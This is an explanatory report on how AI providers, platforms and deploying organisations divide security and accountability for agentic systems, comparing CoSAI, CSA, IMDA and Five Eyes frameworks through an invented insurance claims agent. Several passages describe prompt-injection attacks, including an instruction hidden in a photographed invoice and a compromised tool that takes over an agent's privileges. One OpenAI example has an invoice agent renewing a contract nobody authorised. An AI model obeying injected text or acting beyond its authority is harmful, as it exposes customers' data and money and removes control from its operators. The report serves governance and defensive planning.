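# Shared responsibility between AI providers and deploying organisations for agentic systems that keep changing

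## Agentic systems, the parties behind them and three meanings of responsibility

An agentic system combines an AI model with tools, memory and permissions so that it can plan and act with limited human intervention. Companies use such systems to write software, answer customers, process invoices and move money. A single company rarely builds and runs the whole system. One firm trains the model, another supplies the software around it, a third rents out the servers, and the deploying organisation decides what the agent may read and do. All of them keep changing their parts after the agent is deployed. Shared responsibility means dividing security and oversight duties among these parties. Disputes concern who must act, who is accountable and who must pay when an agent that nobody fully controls causes harm.

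### What an agentic system consists of

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, but most accounts describe a similar loop. Unlike a chatbot, which takes a question and returns text, an agent plans a step, carries it out, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a business traveller who asks Claude, the company's AI model, to submit a batch of receipts. Claude transcribes each photo, categorises the expense and files it in the employer's system. When the system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, Claude may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

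The loop changes how harm comes about. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that chatbots often do damage through a person who acts on their output, whereas an agent can do it directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a mild case in which Anthropic gave Claude an office vending machine to run at a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently enough, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These losses came from a run of small commercial decisions rather than a single bad answer.

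Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: model, harness, tools and environment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its system prompt (instructions that apply to every task), context, tools and default settings. Tools are services the model can call, such as email or expense software; without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also lists external data and memory (information the agent stores and uses later). The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also counts controls and logs as components.

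IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human steps in. An agent with wide freedom to plan may only be able to read a database, while one that follows a rigid script may be able to delete it.

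### The parties

The model provider trains the model and releases new versions. The agent-platform provider supplies the harness, often with ready-made tools. A cloud host supplies the computing power on which both may run. The application developer combines the model, harness and tools into a product for a particular job. The deployer configures the system and uses it under its own authority, which is close to the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer. Tool suppliers maintain the outside services that the agent calls, and users give the agent its tasks or review its work.

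Published lists divide the roles in the chain differently. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, has eight roles, including separate ones for supplying data, serving the model to customers and governing its use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) draws on a scheme with five. IMDA has six and is the only one of the three to give tool suppliers their own role. That difference matters more than the number of roles, because outside tools are common. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

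One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs. HubSpot's Breeze product lets businesses assemble agents from templates. HubSpot controls the software that coordinates the agents' steps, but it takes its models from OpenAI and leaves much of the design to its customers. Perplexity makes the Comet browser, so it has direct access to the environment where its agent acts. A bank that built an agent in-house and used it would be both system provider and deployer in IMDA's scheme. Staufer and colleagues observe that even the more integrated companies have limited control over what happens between their agents and outside tools.

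### An invented example: the insurer's claims agent

A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to settle small household claims. The agent runs on a hosted model. It reads claims as they arrive, emails policyholders about missing documents and can pay up to €500 on its own. The insurer's software team built the application, so the insurer is both application developer and deployer. Its claims handlers are the users. Policyholders also deal with the agent but had no say in choosing it.

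| Component | In the claims agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model that the platform calls over the internet | Model provider |
| Harness | Planning loop, basic system prompt, default settings | Agent-platform provider |
| Computing | Servers that run the platform | Cloud host |
| Instructions | Claims policy; a rule to pass doubtful claims to a handler | Insurer |
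| Data | Claims files and policy records | Insurer |
| Document reader | A service that turns photographed invoices into text and amounts | Outside tool supplier |
| Email and payment tools | Links to the insurer's own mail and payment systems | Insurer |
| Permissions | Read claims, send email, pay up to €500 | Insurer |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps on past claims and repair firms | The insurer sets the rules; the platform stores the notes; the agent writes them |

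The insurer's rules on large payments and doubtful claims look similar but work differently. The payment system itself rejects any sum above €500 that lacks a handler's approval, so no change in the model can lift that limit. The rule about doubtful claims is only a written instruction to the model, and a new version of the model may treat fewer claims as doubtful. IMDA advises organisations to consider fixed, system-level rules over written instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. However, the €500 limit applies to each payment separately, so it would not stop a hundred wrong payments of €480.

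### Task responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" covers at least three duties, and arguments about agents go wrong when people switch from one to another. Task responsibility is the duty to carry out a piece of work, such as testing or logging. Accountability is the duty to answer for whether somebody did that work and for what followed. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

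Responsibility in each of the three senses can fall on a different party. Suppose the agent-platform provider has promised the insurer to test, before each release, whether the agent keeps claimants' files apart, and has hired a security firm to do the testing. The firm skips a test. A week later the agent emails one policyholder's medical report to another, and a court orders the insurer to compensate the person whose report leaked. The security firm had the task of testing. The platform provider must answer to the insurer for the missing test and cannot discharge that duty by blaming its contractor. The insurer must pay the compensation, although it neither ran the test nor chose the firm.

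CoSAI makes a similar distinction in its tables, which mark "Responsible" and "Accountable" separately. For identity and access management, the cloud platform is responsible and the organisation using the system is accountable. For content filtering, that organisation is responsible and the model provider is accountable. CoSAI does not always keep the two terms separate, however. It calls its scheme an accountability framework, then says the scheme shows who is responsible for each component.

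Those tables are compatible with IMDA's position that organisations, as deployers, remain accountable for what their agents decide and do, because deployers and model providers answer to different parties. The insurer answers to its policyholders and its regulator for the whole service, while the model provider answers to its customers for the model. An arrangement that settles only one of these relationships leaves the other unresolved.

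Liability is decided under its own rules, and a deployer may have to pay for what its system tells a customer. CoSAI describes a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot made a promise that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The chatbot could cause harm only if the customer relied on what it wrote, whereas the insurer's agent can cause harm directly by sending the money or the medical report itself.

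### Four sources of change

The parties need to revisit their agreement on how to divide the work because the claims agent keeps changing after its first day. These changes come from four sources.

In an update, the model provider may replace the model, and the platform provider may rewrite the basic system prompt or change a default. Anthropic acknowledges that one new generation of models can meaningfully shift what agents can do. For the insurer, an update might improve how the agent reads handwritten claims and also change which claims it treats as doubtful.

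The deployer changes its configuration, which covers its choices of instructions, data, tools, permissions, memory and approval rules. Some changes are formal decisions, such as raising the payment limit to €800, while others develop gradually through habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so the figures probably show a change in how users supervise the agent more than a loss of interest in doing so. The figures come mostly from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check. Even so, the approval rules in force after a year may differ a good deal from those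 assessed at the start.

Outside tools also change when their suppliers choose to update them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may load new software packages while they run, which exposes the agent to code that the deployer has not examined. In their example, the owner of a procurement agent gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. In the insurer's case, the weak point could be the document reader, whose output goes straight into the material the model uses to decide what to pay.

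Unlike the system's other parts, the agent's own memory can change its behaviour without anybody issuing a new version or editing a setting, so there is no release date on which to schedule a test. Suppose the claims agent has recorded that one repair firm's invoices have always been in order. It may then check that firm's next invoice less closely, and a fraudster who learns of the pattern can exploit it.

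These changes are hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. According to the Australian guidance, agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical, partly because the models are somewhat random and partly because the surrounding context shifts. A handler who sees the agent approve a claim that it would have queried last month cannot tell from that one decision whether the model, the tool or the memory changed, or whether nothing did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists how oversight duties should change when an agent is updated, reconfigured or connected to new tools as an open research problem.

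### Who controls the model and who sees the use

The need to share the work is widely accepted. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, asks model developers, deployers and users to make deliberate choices about an agent's design and the limits of its authority. However, these parties do not have the same information on which to base their choices.

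Anthropic acknowledges that when other companies build agents on Claude, it receives their requests one at a time and has no reliable way to link them into a session. In its study of nearly a million tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool), Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none, and Anthropic could not see any review that happened later inside a customer's systems. With Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Its limited view of other companies' agents therefore results from the division of roles between provider and customer, and more diligence by the provider would only partly correct it.

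Deployers have the opposite problem. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes. The customer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, and 25 of the 30 agents in the Index had no published internal safety results. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point from a legal perspective. Model providers have more expertise and resources, but they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular combination of harness, tools and environment. Those who know that combination depend on information from the model provider.

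A company that both makes the model and runs the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, avoids part of this. Most companies cannot do the same, because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which three companies develop.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. No single party has all of these for the claims agent. The model provider can change the model, but it cannot see that the agent has then begun to pay invoices it used to query. The insurer can see the wrong payments and stop the agent, but it cannot repair the model or find out for itself what changed.

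## Frameworks that assign each component to a party

Industry groups and governments have tried to address this mismatch by specifying in advance which party is responsible for each part of an agentic system. Most started from cloud computing, where suppliers and customers have long divided responsibility for security.

### The cloud rule

In cloud computing, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. For example, the provider is responsible if someone steals a disk from the data centre, while the customer is responsible if it leaves patient records open to the public. How much the customer must secure depends on the service. If it rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), it secures the operating system and everything that runs on it. On a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS), it secures its own application and data.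 With a finished application (software as a service, or SaaS), it secures little beyond accounts, settings and data.

ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* recommends this rule as a blueprint for AI. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) applies the three kinds of service directly to AI. Vendors of copilots and AI browsers would have to enforce permissions and confine extensions, while customers would vet the extensions they add. An organisation that builds its own agents on top of a model would be responsible for the design, the data flows and day-to-day security. The model provider would remain responsible for the model's integrity and the safeguards on its platform.

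The rule works in the cloud largely because a rented server runs the customer's program and makes no decisions of its own, so a fault usually lies in either the provider's part or the customer's. But in the insurer's claims agent, the model provider's component decides which of the insurer's invoices to pay. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, points out that conventional software typically follows a path its developers defined, while an agent may take actions they did not anticipate.

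Agents also make stored data more dangerous. A malicious sentence in an ordinary cloud database does nothing by itself, but once an agent retrieves it, it can affect the agent's behaviour as directly as an instruction from the user, as OpenAI also warns. The customer's data can then change what the provider's component does, so the fault is split between the two sides.

Finally, the cloud rule covers only two parties. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. It wants the industry to divide accountability for the decisions and outcomes that the chain produces. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) took a more conservative approach and kept the layers but added to them.

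### CoSAI's layers, roles and one-party rule

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May, has five layers. The business and usage layer covers company policy and industry regulations. The information layer covers data and what agents may do with it. The application layer is the product that a developer builds on a model, and the platform layer consists of the services that host and run the model. The model provider layer covers training, documentation and the model's supply chain. According to CoSAI, the older three-layer cloud models did not address the governance of training data or the boundaries of agentic systems.

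CoSAI's eight roles do not match the layers one to one. Model providers, data providers and application developers each belong to a single layer. Platform providers share the platform layer with the firms that serve a model to customers, and users share the business layer with governance staff. Agentic providers, which supply the harness, belong to both the application and platform layers. Across all the roles, there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", though others may carry out the work or support it.

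CoSAI's component tables list 17 components and assign each to a single accountable party. The application developer is accountable for the security of integrations, the cloud provider for computing infrastructure and the model provider for the model's safety systems. The organisation that uses the system is accountable for finding AI tools that its staff have adopted without permission.

However, the tables reduce the eight roles to five columns at most. One column covers both the deploying organisation and its end users, so the insurer and its claims handlers become the same party. More important, the agentic provider, which writes the basic system prompt and chooses the default settings, has the entry "Support" in all twelve rows where it has a column. It is therefore accountable for no component in these tables, although CoSAI elsewhere gives it primary responsibility for safety controls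 around the use of tools.

CoSAI then considers how the division changes with the kind of service the customer buys. To the three cloud services it adds Agent-PaaS, a platform for building and coordinating agents, such as CrewAI Enterprise. The claims agent belongs in that column. The customer's entries in the matrix are:

| Layer | AI-SaaS (finished application) | AI-PaaS (managed platform) | Agent-PaaS (agent platform) | IaaS (rented infrastructure) |
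|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

Eleven of the twenty cells are marked "Shared", including four of the five that apply to the insurer. These cells can still fit the one-party rule if the parties share task responsibility but only one of them is accountable. CoSAI defines "Shared" as complementary obligations on each side. In *CoSAI Wizards*, an unofficial tool based on an earlier draft, a "shared" party does or supports the work, while a single primary party remains the accountable owner.

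The provider's entries are harder to defend because they contradict the customer's entries for rented infrastructure. All twenty provider entries read "Provider-managed", which CoSAI defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. On rented infrastructure, the customer's entry for the same layer is "Customer-owned", which means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls.

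CoSAI's longer lists are more useful because they replace the labels with tasks. On an agent platform, the customer defines the agents' workflows and boundaries, while the provider runs the software that coordinates their steps. The customer selects and configures tools from the provider's catalogue. The customer also decides when a human may override an agent, and the provider builds the override mechanism. The customer's entry goes back to "Shared" only for coordination among several agents.

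### A prompt injection, party by party

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. CoSAI's worked example is an injection that gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. It makes four parties accountable:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, the description it publishes with a model.
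- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for guardrails, checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying its data, defining what the chatbot could access and maintaining procedures for incidents.

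CoSAI argues that the parties can then ask which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one, rather than whose fault the leak was. This helps the engineers on duty because the application developer knows at once that the access controls are its job and can cut off the database without waiting to find out whether the model was at fault.

However, the example does not name anyone accountable for the leak itself, even though all four controls can fail together. CoSAI also does not specify how susceptible a model must be before its provider has failed in its duty. A provider that discloses in its model card that the model sometimes obeys hidden instructions can argue that it gave fair warning, and a developer can reply that no guardrail catches everything.

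CoSAI goes further and assigns responsibility for the text that enters the model. A customer that builds on a platform is accountable for what users type and for the system prompt. The agentic provider is accountable for the prompts the agent uses to plan and call tools, and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. CoSAI lists responsibility for retrieved documents as "Shared".

This finer table helps the insurer less than it should. Suppose a fraudster submits a photographed invoice containing a faintly printed instruction for the agent to approve it. The document reader converts the instruction to text, and the model follows it. The insurer is accountable for the invoice if it counts as user input, but accountability is shared if it counts as a retrieved document. The table has no entry for the document reader's supplier because CoSAI has no separate role for suppliers of outside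 tools.

### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI also makes the division depend on how independently the agent works. It adapted its six levels from SAE J3016, the standard that classifies automated driving. (It also numbers its five layers L1 to L5 in places, which invites confusion.)

| Autonomy level | What the human does | CoSAI's example | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
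| L0: no automation | All of the work; the system only informs | Search | End user or organisation |
| L1: human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | End user or organisation |
| L2: human-approved | Reviews and approves plans | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3: human-supervised | Monitors actively | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4: human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
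| L5: full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

The reasoning is that a person who approves each step can fairly answer for it, while a person who sees only the results depends on guardrails that others built. At the two highest levels, the deploying organisation remains accountable for the agent's operating limits, escalation policies and the ability to intervene. CoSAI also sets out tiers of human intervention, from soft guidance to emergency shutdown.

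A single agent can operate at more than one level. The claims agent pays €480 without approval, which is roughly L4, but needs a handler's approval to pay €700, which is L2. Under CoSAI's guidance, the insurer, as application developer, is therefore solely accountable for the agent's behaviour in the €700 payment, but shares accountability with the platform provider in the €480 payment.

The deployer determines the level. CoSAI asks organisations to classify their agents and, from L3 upward, to review the classification every quarter. If the insurer raises the payment limit from €500 to €800, more payments move to L4, and some of the accountability shifts to a platform provider that may not know about the change. Users' habits can cause the same shift. For example, experienced users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval more often. Accountability starts to be shared at L4, but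 CoSAI only recommends contract clauses that hold agentic providers accountable at L5.

The gentler reading of "shared" no longer works at these levels, because CoSAI writes that the agentic provider assumes "shared accountability" with the developer, which makes both parties accountable. Its table of evidence requirements also lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. The one-party rule holds for the components in CoSAI's tables but not for the actions of an autonomous agent.

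### Whether finer slicing saves the rule

The obvious fix is to divide the work into smaller pieces until each has one owner. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, the security consultant Chuvala (2026) does this for companies that use Claude. A company that runs its application on Cloudflare's servers and calls the model through Anthropic has two platform providers. Chuvala treats the application's uptime and the model's availability as separate activities, so that Cloudflare alone is accountable for the first and Anthropic alone for the second. If the company buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock instead, Amazon is accountable for the platform and Anthropic only for the model.

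OpenAI divides responsibility for credentials in a similar way. A platform that stores a customer's credentials has to protect them and enforce the limits of the access they give. The customer has to restrict, configure and check the access it grants. The platform has failed in its duty if someone steals a password from it, while the customer has failed if the password opened every account in the company when the agent needed only one.

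Agent behaviour is harder to divide by component. As Anthropic acknowledges, it depends on all of an agent's parts working together, and a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness. In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit. Every component permits the payment, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

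One could add "staying within the task" to the list of components and make the application developer accountable for it. The rule would then hold on paper. Similarly, if a model update leads the claims agent to treat fewer claims as doubtful, the insurer can still be accountable under the framework for the agent's judgement of claims, even though it did not make the update and cannot undo it. Dividing the components more finely can always produce a single accountable party, but it cannot give that party the means to prevent the failure. In cases like this, it tends to make one party accountable while another has those means.

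CoSAI's own commentary, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), has the same problem. In its example, a financial firm uses an agent to negotiate contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the developer for the guardrails, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding when a human must be involved. If the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, CoSAI says the firm should have settled who is responsible for that failure before deploying the agent, but does not say who that would be.

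Assigning each component to a party also assumes that investigators can find the component that failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow remit, that approve a payment together. If the payment is wrong, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it difficult to tell which component or design choice caused the error. Percy and Garcez propose organising accountability around the supply chain but putting more weight on monitoring outcomes, so that affected parties can report problems wherever they arise. Their reports would at least reveal a run of wrong payments before anyone had traced the cause to a component.

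Even careful readers of the CoSAI framework disagree about who is accountable for what. Chuvala makes the deploying organisation accountable for the information layer under every kind of service, but CoSAI's evidence table also lists the model provider. A customer and a supplier could therefore both adopt the framework in good faith and sign a contract that they understand differently.

### Dividing by owner, by stage and by deployer

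The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released Agent 3SRM on 22 June 2026. This framework addresses the lack of an overall owner by introducing an Agent Owner, who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and cannot delegate it. Agent 3SRM builds on the association's AI Controls Matrix, which distributes 247 control objectives (security results that an organisation has to achieve) among five supply-chain roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The association found that this matrix did not fully cover agents, which keep memories, use other organisations' tools and hand work to sub-agents, so Agent 3SRM maps the controls onto ten layers of an agent's architecture.

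The Agent Owner role gives an injured party a single place to go, which CoSAI's prompt-injection example lacks. If the insurer owned the claims agent, a policyholder whose medical report leaked could go to the insurer, whichever layer had failed. A sub-agent's mistakes would also lead back to the insurer through the chain of delegation. But the role would not give the insurer access to the model. The insurer would have good reason to demand test results and notice of changes from its suppliers, but whether it got them would depend on its bargaining power.

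Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, reject the search for a single owner of AI risk. They argue that AI affects every part of a company and that only distributed accountability can work, provided that it is explicit and enforced. They object to making one function answer for all AI risk, whereas an Agent Owner answers for one agent and CoSAI's accountable party for one component. A company could therefore distribute accountability in their sense and still name an owner for each agent.

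*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, divides the work by stage. It assigns design mainly to developers, who should give each agent its own identity and build in points where humans can interrupt it. Development is assigned to developers and vendors, who should test the agent against attacks, log its actions by default and provide a way to roll back to an earlier version when it becomes unpredictable. Vendors and operators share deployment and operation, which include modelling threats, extending the agent's access in steps and monitoring it.

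This arrangement follows a product through its life and keeps the vendor involved after the sale, which suits systems that keep changing. But the agencies only mark each stage as "most relevant" to certain audiences, and do not say whether the vendor or the operator is accountable when both neglect a task. They tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies, which leaves open what happens when a vendor's policy conflicts with an operator's. Their firmest advice is that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which leaves less responsibility to divide. An agent that reads medical reports and pays claims would probably not qualify.

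Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version separates platform providers from the firms that build applications on their platforms. It focuses on deployers, advising them on how to fulfil their accountability inside and outside the company, and does not use a matrix to assign components to each party.

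Within the deploying organisation, senior managers set the permitted uses and limits; product teams build, test and monitor the agent; security teams define baseline guardrails and run attack exercises; and users follow the policies and report faults. The deployer should use contracts with outside parties to define each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection. It should also ask suppliers to disclose information about the agent's capabilities and to provide technical features such as logs of tool calls and separate identity tokens for each agent.

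IMDA gives unusually practical advice for when the answers are unsatisfactory. A deployer that finds gaps in the contract should reconsider whether the deployment still fits its risk tolerance. If a supplier lacks the necessary controls, the deployer should consider another product, build its own or narrow what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. The insurer might then let the agent sort claims but not read medical reports. This protects policyholders better than a dispute over a matrix would, but the deployer gives up part of the service because of the supplier's gap.

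### Shifting blame and speeding up repair

A supplier that drafts the division of responsibility can use it to protect itself. AgenFleet sells an agent platform, and its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the company responsible for uptime, isolation between customers, encryption of stored credentials and logging of platform events. The client must review and validate any output it uses in business decisions and vet the outside tools it connects. OpenAI's guide is more general. It gives a provider that runs the agent platform more of the responsibility for securing the service, but the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. CoSAI lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors to its framework, all of which sell or supply technology.

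A vendor may assign review to the client in good faith, since a client usually knows better than its vendor which outputs could hurt its business. But many companies buy agents to avoid reviewing every output, and a vendor that assigns this work to the client shifts the consequences of its product's errors without making the errors less frequent.

The objection is most convincing when the provider chose the defaults. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people direct through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA notes that its developers launched it with limited security controls and that its default settings are permissive. Deployers should therefore tighten the settings, give the agent its own credentials and keep it off devices that hold sensitive data. This is sound advice, but it means every organisation that installs OpenClaw has to compensate for one decision by its developers.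 If a matrix simply lists "configuration" as the customer's duty, a breach through an unchanged default will count as the customer's failure.

The six agencies recommend that both vendors and operators use defaults that fail safely, so that an agent stops and turns to a human when it is uncertain. A stricter scheme could treat each default as a separate component and hold the supplier accountable for it until the deployer changes it. CoSAI similarly makes the agentic provider accountable for planning prompts on a platform, but it does not apply this approach to permissions or approval settings.

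Customers also shift blame. Chuvala reports that many companies have policies that make the AI provider responsible for accuracy, and considers this incompatible with CoSAI's framework because the customer decides how much error to accept and how to design the application. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) describes how the model company blames the product company's configuration, the product company blames the customer's deployment, and the customer blames undocumented changes by whoever installed the system.

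CoSAI defends naming owners on the grounds that the longer the parties take to establish who should act, the longer they take to fix the fault. This is plausible, but CoSAI supports it with examples rather than measured repair times. The two real cases it relies on are also poor evidence for dividing duties between companies. In one, the airline chatbot misstated the bereavement policy, and in the other, customers talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. CoSAI attributes both to nobody having settled who decided what the chatbots could promise. That is a good argument for naming an owner within the airline or the dealership, but it gives little evidence on whether a matrix would have made their suppliers respond faster.

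Naming an owner also speeds up only the actions that owner can take. The insurer's staff may stop the claims agent sooner if they know the decision is theirs, but a repair to the model still has to wait for the model provider, and being assigned the task in a table gives the provider no particular reason to hurry. CoSAI concedes that its framework does not define consequences for a party that fails to meet its responsibilities, and leaves those to regulation, contracts and company policy. Until a contract provides a remedy for such failures, a supplier risks very little by accepting the responsibilities the matrix assigns to it.

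### Evidence of adoption

There is little public evidence that organisations use these schemes to divide duties with their suppliers. CoSAI names contributors to its framework but no company that has used it. In June, Chuvala reported that mappings for individual providers, starting with xAI, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex, were still only planned. Chuvala wrote the mapping for Claude independently, without the endorsement of Anthropic or CoSAI, and sells consulting on the subject. It is too early to conclude much from the lack of cases. CoSAI's implementation plan allows 30 days for assessment, 90 for implementation and another year for the framework to mature, so even an organisation that began on the day of publication would still be in the last phase.

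Wider surveys suggest that many companies still need to set up basic AI governance before they divide duties for an agent. BSI (2026), the British standards body, cites one survey in which 13% of respondents had aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. In BSI's own research, 47% of organisations used formal AI governance processes and 30% had processes for assessing AI risk. These figures cover AI in general and do not measure how many companies have agreed on a division of duties for an agent.

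The best evidence of practice comes from the company cases that IMDA publishes with its framework. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and human reviewers validate and approve them. The drug company MSD confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software by default, because suppliers test their agents within their own products and may not have tested them working across several products. IMDA collected these cases to illustrate good practice, so they show that large companies can work this way, but not how many do or whether the framework prompted them to.

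PwC Singapore comes closest to a full division of duties. It uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner is responsible for ensuring that the application is appropriate and has human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists review the drafts before anyone relies on them. The in-house development team monitors changes in the model and handles updates through PwC's usual change management, so that end users do not have to. All four parties are inside PwC, and the case does not cover what the model's supplier must tell PwC before changing the model.

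## How providers change systems already in use

How much a customer such as PwC learns before a provider changes a system depends largely on which part is changing. Providers usually announce a new model and give it a name and a price, but they may change a setting on their servers without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. Such an update can be a change to a safety filter, and need not involve new weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

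### Six kinds of update

An application requests a model by name, and some names are aliases that the provider can point at new weights. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions behind that name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, each time recommending a different model for production. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name on 28 May, it promised in its *Model Release Notes* that responses would be less bullet-heavy. Even a small change like this could break a program that extracts data from the bullets.

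When a provider releases a new dated version, the old one keeps running and customers decide when to move. They can stay on the old version until the provider retires it and starts refusing requests for it.

The serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that run the model. A provider may store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation) or send requests to different machines, and either can change the answers that the same weights produce. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

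Safety filters check requests, answers or an agent's whole run. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API (the interface through which software calls a model) does not have this filter. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for misalignment during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. This gives deployers that move to the model an added safeguard, but it can also stop their jobs partway through.

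The last kind of update changes the harness. In October 2026 OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API, a hosted service for running agents. Compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit within the model's limits, now runs in the background and may use more tokens, the units of text customers pay for. OpenAI announced the change and offered a setting that restores the old behaviour. Customers have less control over a harness's hidden prompts.

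| Update | Can the deployer see it? | Can it delay it? | Can it refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | If the provider announces it | If the provider also offers a fixed version | Only until the fixed version retires |
| New dated version | Yes | Yes | Only until the old version retires |
| Retirement of a version | Yes, from the notice | Sometimes, by paying for dedicated capacity | No |
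| Serving infrastructure | Seldom, and often only after a fault | Rarely | Only by changing host or model |
| Safety filters | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if the provider offers a setting or an alternative |
| Harness defaults and prompts | Defaults often, prompts seldom | Sometimes | Defaults often, hidden prompts rarely |

The table assumes that the deployer deals directly with the party making the change. The insurer with the claims agent instead reaches the model through its agent-platform provider, which decides whether to request an alias or a fixed version and may not let the insurer choose.

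### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code became noticeably worse in the spring of 2026, although its models had not changed. The fullest account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* of 23 April, attributes weeks of complaints to three changes in the harness.

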